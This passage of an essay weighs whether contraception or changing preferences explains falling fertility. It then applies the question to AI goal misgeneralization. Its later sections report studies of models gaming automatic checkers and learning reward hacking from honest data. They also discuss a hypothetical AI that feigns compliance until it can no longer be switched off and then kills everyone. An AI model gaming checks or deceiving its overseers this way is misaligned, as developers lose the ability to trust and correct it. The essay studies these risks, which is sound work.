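| Lowest | 33% | 13% |
| Second | 22% | 11% |
| Third | 19% | 12% |
| Highest | 13% | 15% |

Among men who had at least one child, income made no clear difference to how many they had. Fieder and Huber suggest that women prefer partners with more resources, which leaves poorer men more likely to stay single and childless. Their data can't rule out that fatherhood also raised men's incomes, because they measured income in 2000, when nearly all of these men had finished having children. A man with a family to support may work longer hours or push harder for promotion.

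American results now point in the same direction. Fieder and Huber cite a 2006 analysis of the General Social Survey by the sociologist Rosemary Hopcroft, who found that men with higher incomes had more children but women with higher incomes did not. Hopcroft (2022) reports that higher-income men have more children even among fathers, which differs from the Swedish pattern. Income also seems to matter more than it used to for whether a man ever marries. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *More Babies for the Rich*, income explained 2.5 percent of the variance in whether American men born between 1890 and 1910 had ever married, and around 20 percent for those born in 1973.

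These men and their partners could all get contraceptives. Pérusse had supposed that contraception and monogamy had broken the link between men's status and how many children they have, but the link seems to have persisted despite both, at least when status is measured by income. The link now depends largely on which men find someone who wants to have children with them.

Studies of status don't explain why families are small, because they compare men within the same country. Rich men may have more children than poor men, but both have far fewer than most men had two centuries ago. To learn whether contraception caused this decline, we have to compare populations with and without it.

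### Smaller families before the pill

European fertility began to fall about two centuries before the contraceptive pill went on sale, and well before anyone made a rubber condom. In many parts of sub-Saharan Africa, women can get modern contraceptives but still have large families on average. In *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics*, Alvergne and Stevens (2021) conclude from these facts that modern contraception is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for fertility to decline.

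*Understanding variation in human fertility* (Sear, Lawson and colleagues, 2016) notes that contraception and abortion have existed throughout recorded history. Customs also kept births down without anyone having to prevent a particular pregnancy. In historical Europe many people married late, and in some western European countries a quarter of women had no children, as is still the case. In sub-Saharan Africa, long breastfeeding and a period without sex after each birth spaced children out. A woman who started as early as she could, never breastfed and continued until menopause could have about 15 children, but the highest average recorded in any population is almost 11 per married woman, among the Hutterites, a North American religious community, in the early twentieth century.

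Sear and colleagues also show how much fertility varies where couples do little to limit family size deliberately. Across 70 such populations, the average was 6.1 children per woman, and the population with the highest fertility had 6.5 more children per woman than the one with the lowest. In 70 populations that did limit births, the average was 2.6. Populations without deliberate limits can therefore differ from each other by more than the 3.5 children between the two averages. Birth control is clearly one influence among several, though this comparison covers every method of limiting births, not only modern ones.

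The African evidence is less clear than the European, partly because contraception can be called "available" when a clinic somewhere in the district stocks the pill. UN DESA (2025), a United Nations policy brief, lists poor access, limited knowledge, religious norms and women's lack of say in their relationships among the reasons for lower use in the region. Some of the high fertility there must come from women who would use contraception if they could.

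But many women who have used contraception choose to stop. Alvergne and Stevens review studies of women who give up a method although they still want to avoid pregnancy, and find that side effects are the main reason. Women's greatest fear is that a method will make them infertile, and this fear is especially common among young women without children. If a woman wanted only sex, it would be hard to explain why she would risk a pregnancy now for fear of being unable to have a baby later. Her fear may be medically mistaken, but it is good evidence that she wants children. It also fits poorly with the diversion reading, because her wish for children keeps her from using the supposed obstacle.

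Birth rates are also a poor guide to what women want because one partner, or a mother-in-law, may largely decide how many children a couple has. UN DESA reports that, in 69 countries with data, a quarter of women can't refuse sex with their husband or partner, and nearly one in ten has no choice about using contraception. Some women in Ethiopia and Ghana prefer hormonal methods because they can keep them secret.

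### Caplan's argument

In a 2013 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan makes the simplest case against the idea that contraception explains low fertility. On that account, evolution gave people a desire for sex but not for children, and contraception let them have one without the other. Caplan replies that people could have had sex without reproducing "as soon as cavemen figured out where babies come from", just by withdrawing before ejaculation or doing something other than intercourse. If sex was all they wanted, he argues, they should have stopped having children long ago.

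He adds that the American government issued condoms to a generation of soldiers during the Second World War. These men came home knowing how to prevent births, and they and their wives still produced the baby boom.

Caplan wanted to show that falling fertility is stranger than people think. He would expect evolution to have made the demand for children as resilient as the demand for food, so that people who became rich would have more of them. His argument counts against the view that people never wanted offspring, because they kept having them for thousands of years after they knew how to avoid it. It also counts against the view that a recent invention stopped sex from leading to children, because people always had ways to avoid having them.

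The obvious reply is that the old ways of avoiding children were unreliable or unpleasant. One of Caplan's readers points out that a couple who have sex a hundred times a year can easily defeat a method that works most of the time. The formula for potential conceptions shows how right this is. Suppose a method prevents 90 percent of the conceptions that would otherwise occur, so that the risk from each act falls from 3 percent to 0.3 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show how quickly small risks add up:

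| Method prevents | Chance of conceiving in one year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of conceptions | 26% | 95% |
| 99% of conceptions | 3% | 26% |

A couple using the first method for ten years would almost certainly have at least one unintended pregnancy. About three in four couples using the second would have none. The improvement from a fairly good method to a very good one therefore matters a lot to people who want a long sex life and few children. Before such methods existed, anyone who wanted to be sure of avoiding pregnancy had to give up intercourse, and most people were not willing to do that for years.

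This weakens Caplan's first point. Some past births were probably just a consequence of people wanting sex, so we can't count every birth as one that somebody wanted. It weakens his second point much less, because condoms were reliable enough to have made the baby boom considerably smaller if couples had wanted small families. Another reader suggests that people preferred the risk of another child to using a condom, but that is also a decision about children, and it suggests they didn't much mind having another.

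But the baby boom was only one episode, and fertility fell sharply in rich countries during the 1970s, by which time many women had the pill. Caplan accepts that fertility fell after the pill arrived but thinks the pill's effect is far less clear than people assume. A better contraceptive can reduce births among couples who already want fewer children, but it would have had little effect in 1950 if most couples wanted three or four.

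### Contraceptive use today

Contraception is now an ordinary part of life in most of the world. UN DESA estimates that 871 million women used modern methods in 2024, up from 552 million in 1994. Some of this increase is due to there being more women, but the share of women wanting to avoid pregnancy who used a modern method also rose, from about 70 percent to nearly 78 percent. In sub-Saharan Africa that share nearly doubled, from 29 to 57 percent. Over the same period, average fertility worldwide fell from 2.9 to 2.2 births per woman, and more than two-thirds of people now live in countries where the average is below 2.1.

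According to the UN, more than 250 million women want to avoid pregnancy but don't use a modern method of contraception. WHO's *Family planning/contraception methods* (2025) reports that 164 million women had an unmet need for contraception in 2021. The UN's figure is higher partly because it includes women who rely on older methods such as withdrawal.

Unintended pregnancies have become less common everywhere, according to UN DESA, though women in the poorest countries still face the greatest risk. UNFPA, the UN's population agency, estimates that the contraceptives it supplied in 2024 prevented 18 million of them. Yet they remain common even where contraceptives are easy to get. Sear and colleagues cite estimates that nearly half of all pregnancies in both Europe and the United States are unintended. Some of these pregnancies are disasters and others only came a year early, so the estimates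 don't mean that half of all children are unwanted.

Women in the same countries also tend to have fewer children than they say they would like. Some people have a baby they didn't plan, while others wait for a better job or a suitable partner until it is too late. This second group wanted children, so they don't fit the explanation that people want no children and technology lets them have none.

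### Technology and the decision to use it

Europeans who wanted fewer children managed to have fewer without modern methods, and Americans with condoms had more when they wanted more. Judging by these cases, the decision to have a small family explains most of the long fall in fertility. Modern methods explain a smaller part, mainly by preventing pregnancies that people were already trying to avoid with less effective ones. The evidence doesn't support a percentage for either. Contraception would account for a large part of low fertility if couples had just as much sex without it, as Pérusse's calculation assumed, but people adjust their behavior to the number of children they want.

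Contraception and the decision to have fewer children also affect each other. Alvergne and Stevens describe a review of 63 developing countries that found family planning programmes both met an existing demand for contraception and increased it, by persuading people of the benefits of small families. A woman who has never heard of a reliable method may not ask herself how many children she wants, but may begin to have a preference once she can choose. Some of what we credit to the decision is therefore an indirect effect of contraception.

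Researchers disagree about why people came to want fewer children. Besides Turke's suggestion that parents lost the help of their relatives, Sear and colleagues describe two explanations. One is that people copy those with high status, who began having fewer children when education and careers became the way to get ahead. The other is the embodied capital theory, from the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and colleagues. Among foragers, extra care or teaching stops improving a child's prospects fairly soon. In an economy that rewards education, investing more in each child keeps improving those prospects for much longer. Parents who evolved to notice when further investment stops being useful will then invest more in each child and have fewer of them.

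A study of four generations in Sweden, which Sear and colleagues describe, tested whether such parents still serve their fitness by having a few successful children who leave many grandchildren. The descendants of people with small families did better at school and earned more as adults, but they gained hardly any reproductive advantage. If Kaplan is right, an old mechanism is producing a result that selection would not have favoured, much as in the standard contraception example. But that mechanism governs how parents provide for their children and has little to do with sexual desire.

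European families began to shrink long before modern contraception arrived, which weakens the idea that contraception diverted sex from producing children. Modern methods may have mainly changed how much sex people can have for a given number of children. A couple in eighteenth-century Europe who wanted only two children would have had to marry late, abstain for long periods or rely on withdrawal, while a couple who want two today can marry at twenty and have sex whenever they like.

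## What each reading implies for trained AI systems

Developers train a language model by adjusting the numbers inside it, first so that it predicts text and then so that its answers resemble good examples or earn high scores. Reinforcement learning, the method that uses scores, strengthens whatever led the model to a high score. Like natural selection, training acts on what a system does and only indirectly on what it wants. Writers on AI therefore treat contraception as a precedent, but its implications for AI depend on what people originally wanted.

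### What a developer should worry about

If people only ever wanted sex, the mismatch existed from the beginning and ancestral conditions hid it. A developer in the same position would see good behaviour all through training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains mathematically why training may leave such a goal alone. Suppose an agent scores one point for reaching the cheese in a maze and nothing otherwise, and the cheese is nearly always in the same corner. If it is somewhere else in a fraction *ε* of the training mazes, an agent that has learned to go to the corner will do almost perfectly:

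*average score = 1 − ε*

If the cheese is outside the corner in one maze out of a thousand, the corner-seeker averages 0.999, against 1 for an agent that wants the cheese, so training for a high average barely distinguishes between them. The paper proves that a different objective, which judges an agent by its largest expected shortfall in any maze, does better. The corner-seeker does terribly by this standard because it gets nothing in some mazes. Developers who accept this reading should look for situations that separate the intended goal from its likely proxies, and include them in training before the system meets them in use.

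If contraception diverted a drive that was aimed at reproduction, new conditions and new means could also divert an AI system from the aim it was trained to have. Even careful tests before release could miss the problem, because it would not exist yet. Developers would have to keep watching as the system's surroundings and tools changed. People invented contraceptives, so a system that is good at inventing could create the conditions in which its training no longer works. dynomight blames much of the gap between human behaviour and reproductive fitness on intelligence for this reason, since beings that plan can find ways to get what they like without the result that used to come with it. The history of family size gives little support for the idea that taking the new means away would restore the old behaviour, though someone who holds the diversion view might hope so.

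The bonding view has a more modest lesson about diagnosis. A couple using the pill looks like a complete failure of the sex drive only to someone who thinks sex had just one function. Similarly, a developer who sees a model behaving oddly should check everything that training encouraged. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to teach its Gemini 3 Flash model "appropriate agency" with examples in which the model asked for clarification of vague requests. Each example was sensible, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

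Sotala, who thinks that wanting children is a separate desire from the sex drive, finds the human case encouraging because people have kept wanting children and caring for them through the arrival of farming, cities and the pill. He compares training an AI to care about human values with selecting people to care about their offspring. Sexual desire is also some reason for optimism, since it appears reliably at puberty, before any sexual experience and after a decade of learning that the genes did not control. If selection could produce such specific and durable desires, developers with better tools might be able to do so too.

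### The exchange between Sotala and Gao

Sotala argues that natural selection has no constant target, because it favours whichever traits do well at the time. For example, bacteria that make a poison and its antidote have an advantage while they are rare. Once all their neighbours have the antidote, making the poison wastes resources, and selection favours bacteria that no longer make it. A developer can reward the same thing throughout training, so Sotala expects AI systems to end up closer to their target than people did.

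Leo Gao replies that reinforcement learning has shifting standards too. AlphaGo, the program that learned to play Go, might have won early games with a tactic that later opponents learned to block. Sotala answers that AlphaGo always earned its reward by winning, whereas the bacteria are like a program that gets rewarded first for winning and then for losing. Gao thinks the main argument works whether or not the target stays constant.

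That argument is about consequences. Gao agrees that people still have roughly the drives that selection gave them, and says nobody in the debate needs to claim otherwise. The same drives can have very different results when circumstances change. Gao imagines an AI with a drive to make tiny metal squiggles. As long as people can switch it off, it keeps them happy because that is the best way to go on making squiggles. If they can no longer switch it off, the same drive leads it to kill everyone and make squiggles.

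Sotala responded by separating two claims he thought he had conflated. He accepts the weak claim, that the original purpose of the process that created a drive doesn't guarantee what the drive will do in new conditions. The strong claim is that the human record gives us good reason to expect a trained system's behaviour to become practically unrecognizable. He rejects this because most people still want children and many go to great lengths to have them.

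Gao answered that the argument makes only the weak claim, which is enough to justify expecting a drastic change. Some drives, such as the one behind breathing, more or less consist of a behaviour. With others, such as curiosity or the fear of death, people reason about what to do, so their behaviour can change suddenly when the facts change. For most of history nobody tried to eradicate a disease, because nobody knew how. Then people learned how diseases work and wiped out smallpox, out of curiosity, altruism and fear of death, which are all very old drives.

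Sotala agrees that the actions were new but doubts that they amount to a swerve. If we told ancient people about a group with magic that could destroy a disease forever, they would understand why the group used it, and those who had lost relatives to the disease might cheer. Even a tribal warrior who despised office work could come to see it as another way to win respect. He thinks an AI that extended its drives to new situations in this way would mostly please us.

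This reply is less reassuring than it sounds, because the ancient people who approve of the smallpox campaign share the drives behind it, whereas a developer may not share the drives that training has produced. If an AI cared about getting high ratings from its users, it might find new ways of getting them that seemed natural to other systems with the same drive but horrified its users. Sotala's examples show that behaviour can change enormously while still serving the same drive, but this is comforting only if the drive was a good one, which a developer can't assume.

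But Gao's weak claim doesn't support the strong one by itself. We can't predict how bad a drive's new consequences will be, or how often they will occur, just from knowing that they are possible. In the human case, birth rates have fallen, but people also spend their savings on IVF, so the result can fairly be described as a large but partial departure.

### Whether evolution succeeded

To judge how large the departure was, dynomight asks how well evolution broke reproduction down into simpler sub-goals, such as finding food or a mate, and how well it got people to pursue them. Dynomight counts only goals that were closely tied to reproduction among our ancestors, so that an activity like watching short videos doesn't count as a success just because people are very good at it.

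dynomight then takes seven goals from a psychologists' list and scores how strongly people today pursue each, where 10 means as strongly as ever. The scores are admittedly made up:

| Goal | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Physical needs such as food and warmth | 9.5 |
| Safety | 9 |
| Friends and family | 6 |
| Status | 10 |
| Finding a mate | 8 |
| Keeping a mate | 8 |
| Parenting | 7 |

The average is 8.2, so dynomight concludes that people still pursue their sub-goals remarkably well and that evolution failed mainly in the sub-goals it produced. For example, nothing on the list would lead a man to donate sperm at every opportunity.

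The division is more useful than the scores. In AI, it corresponds to the difference between rewarding the wrong thing and rewarding the right thing but getting a system that pursues something else. These faults need different repairs. People who think we only wanted sex will say the sub-goals were poorly chosen from the start, while those who think we also want children can say they were chosen much better, since parenting is on the list. dynomight objects that the parenting score may matter most, because birth rates are falling mainly among people who could have more children but don't care enough to. Averaging the scores hides this, since a ten for status doesn't make up for a seven in parenting.

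In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell sets aside the sub-goals and looks only at the result. A "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities leap forward and its good behaviour fails to keep up. Cannell argues that humans are an enormous success measured by how many copies of their genes exist, and estimates that they outnumber a typical great ape species by more than ten thousand to one. If intelligence tended to break the link with reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier species whose intelligence led them to stop breeding, but as far as Cannell knows there are none.

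Commenters object that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, rather than large populations. One imagines a gene that makes its carriers breed slightly more, while each copy makes the whole species breed slightly less. The gene would spread to everyone, even if it drove the species to extinction. A gene with the reverse effects would disappear, although it would have made the species more numerous. Cannell replies that competition between groups holds such harmful genes back, and that humans are a success by any reasonable measure.

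The commenters are right about what selection favours, so the size of the population doesn't show that people pursue what selection favours. But Cannell is asking whether the mismatch was a catastrophe, and so far it hasn't been. This is only weak evidence against the view that a mismatch must end in disaster, because we have one case and, as Cannell acknowledges, we would not be here to discuss it if our ancestors had stopped reproducing. Humans also became numerous mainly through farming and medicine, which show how well human abilities carried over to new conditions. The worry about an AI is that its goals won't carry over even if its abilities do.

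### Naming the goal

In 2023, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander pointed out a difference between evolution and AI developers that could make the precedent obsolete. For most of the history of life, selection worked on animals that couldn't understand words, and a genome can't contain the idea of a child or a woman, which a brain has to learn. So the genes had to rely on crude signals, such as the pleasure of genital friction. A language model already has the idea of a child, so he suggested that developers could just tell it to want children, and might avoid failures like contraception altogether.

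He still expected another kind of failure, which he compares to fetishes. Genes somehow direct the developing brain towards features that usually identify a suitable partner, but a few people become attracted to feet, latex or cartoon mice instead. They received roughly the same signal as everyone else and generalized it differently, with no new technology involved. On this account, the danger for AI is that a model will learn something close to what its developers meant, even though it could understand exactly what they meant.

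The classic demonstration of such an error dates from 2022, when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts that when the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents skilfully avoided the obstacles but ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Agents trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner went to that corner whether or not the cheese was there. One could equally call these agents very consistent, since they kept doing exactly what had earned them reward. Either way, the agents couldn't understand words, so the experiments don't show whether naming the goal would have helped.

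*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied models that could read their goal. Each task described some trains, labelled them as eastbound or westbound, and asked for a general rule for telling them apart, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A model could also satisfy a simple automatic checker by listing the eastbound trains by name. To catch this, the researchers renamed the trains and checked the same answer again, because a real rule would still work but a list of the old names would not.

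Each model received 1,000 tasks. In the table, a shortcut is an answer that passed the first check but failed the second. The models above the last row were, or probably were, trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checkers.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks | Hardest tasks solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
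| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4.5 (no such training) | 0 | 2% |

GPT-5 nano took the shortcut in more than a third of the tasks, although every task required a rule. GPT-5 took few shortcuts, but in some of them it disguised a list of names as a rule. Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to training with checkers. The table alone can't establish that, because the models differ in many other ways and Olmo 3 took no shortcuts despite having such training.

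Their controlled experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a smaller Olmo model on the same tasks for about 500 steps and changed only the checker. The copy trained with the simple checker began to take shortcuts about halfway through. By the end, it scored about 3.5 points higher on the simple check than on the strict one, out of a maximum of 10. For the copy trained with the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero. Both copies were given the same request for a rule, so the request alone did not prevent shortcuts when the reward allowed them.

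Naming a habit during training can stop a model from learning it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits and carried them over to other subjects. When the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it for the test, the model answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction mentioned capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals.

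Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction made the Spanish unsurprising, so there was less need for training to change the model's general habits. The model could already speak Spanish when told to. A developer who wrote "you care about people" above every training example might therefore get a model that acts caringly when it sees that sentence but has learned little about acting caringly without it.

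*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports later findings that inoculation prompting only partly protects against cheating in reinforcement learning, and that part of the effect comes from training with any fixed prompt, whatever it is about. The effect still counts against the simple version of Scott Alexander's suggestion, because it shows that a model can understand a named trait without adopting it.

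Training only on good behaviour may not be enough either. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes an experiment with programming problems that each had one incorrect test, so a program could pass every test only by cheating. The researchers encouraged GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests at any cost, and it cheated 28 percent of the time. They kept only the honest solutions, removed the encouragement from the prompts and trained the model on the result. It then cheated more than it had before training. The programs in the training data were honest, but half of the reasoning that came with them mentioned the tests, and about a third included an intention to pass them. When the researchers left the encouragement in the training prompts, training on the same kind of honest solutions made the model cheat less.

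The experiment resembles the case of contraception, where an observer can't tell from the act alone why two people are having sex. The model learned from its reasons as well as its actions. The researchers doubt that this is why leading models cheat, but the experiment shows that a developer who rewards the right act may still strengthen the wrong motive.

Other attempts to name a goal have gone better. Google DeepMind's team trained Gemini 3 Flash on invented articles and discussions describing a Gemini with certain good traits. At first, the model could describe the traits but didn't reliably act on them. Training on conversations that displayed the traits improved its behaviour, even in tests very unlike those conversations. In one test, another model played a therapy client and pressed it to endorse delusions. The articles often helped too, once the team had improved them. Anthropic found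 that examples of good behaviour were often not enough for its Claude models, and that teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better than others worked better.

So developers have the advantage that Scott Alexander describes, but they don't get it just by stating the goal. It helps when the examples, the reasons and the reward all support the same goal.

### Whether the goal will last

Sotala's hopeful lesson was that what training instils may last. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in simple maze agents without language. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes. Twelve trained on a single goal, such as a black diamond, and the other 96 trained on one goal and then another, such as a red cross. The researchers gave every agent choices between two objects, using 276 pairs, many of which included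 colours or shapes that no agent had encountered.

The agents' choices were consistent enough that a simple ranking of the objects, based on some of an agent's choices, predicted its choice in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. After training on a second goal, agents still valued features of their first, even when the two goals had nothing in common. If the goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agents valued that feature more and the second goal's shape less.

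This supports Sotala's view that goals can survive a change of conditions. But Brown and Young also found that agents mostly learned to pursue shapes and paid less attention to colours, although their training had rewarded both equally. The lasting goal may be to pursue whichever feature was easiest to notice. Durable goals help a developer who got them right the first time, but they also make mistakes harder to correct.

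A model can also behave well only under the conditions of its training. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built a small language model that did this. They taught it to answer quiz questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered correctly when the question had the label A and refused when it had the label B, and "Bob" did the opposite. At first the model played each about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on A questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on B questions fell from 0.40 to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label.

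Training had selected the character Alice, who was equally good at A questions however she handled the others. The model had not forgotten the other answers. When the labels were dates, training on questions labelled 2025 left the model doing badly on those labelled 2026 and 2027. The result shows that a model can improve on everything its developers measure while getting worse elsewhere. Barzdukas and colleagues planted these characters, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training has a similar effect.

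dynomight has a further worry about durability, which comes from culture. If AI systems exchanged ideas, the ideas that spread best might be those that encouraged copying and spreading, whatever the developers had intended. Culture has helped to sustain the human desire for children, but it might work against a goal that developers had chosen for an AI.

### Which part of the argument depends on the sex drive

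The AI argument's basic claim, that a process can select for one result and produce a mind that pursues another, depends little on contraception. Whatever our ancestors wanted from sex, they couldn't pursue fitness, because they had no concept of it. Gao's weak claim also holds on every reading, since each allows old drives to have new consequences. The experiments with coins and trains show directly that trained systems can learn a correlate of the intended goal.

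How pessimistic the precedent should make us depends on how we read the sex drive. If people never wanted children, selection failed to instil even a fairly simple goal that was essential to its result, and relied on a proxy instead. If many people do want children for their own sake, as the evidence from infertile couples suggests, selection instilled a goal close to the result, and the shortfall arises because that goal competes with other desires. A developer could reasonably hope to do better by training for fewer competing objectives. The history of family size suggests that people's changing priorities deserve more attention than the arrival of new technology, which would be the main danger on the diversion reading.

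No reading of the sex drive supports the most alarming version of the argument, in which an AI system behaves well because it knows that people could switch it off. Gao's squiggle-maker understands what its overseers want and goes along with them until it no longer has to. People have never had children as a pretence of this kind, and our ancestors didn't know that natural selection existed. Whether an AI might deceive its developers in this way is a serious question, but the evidence has to come from AI systems.
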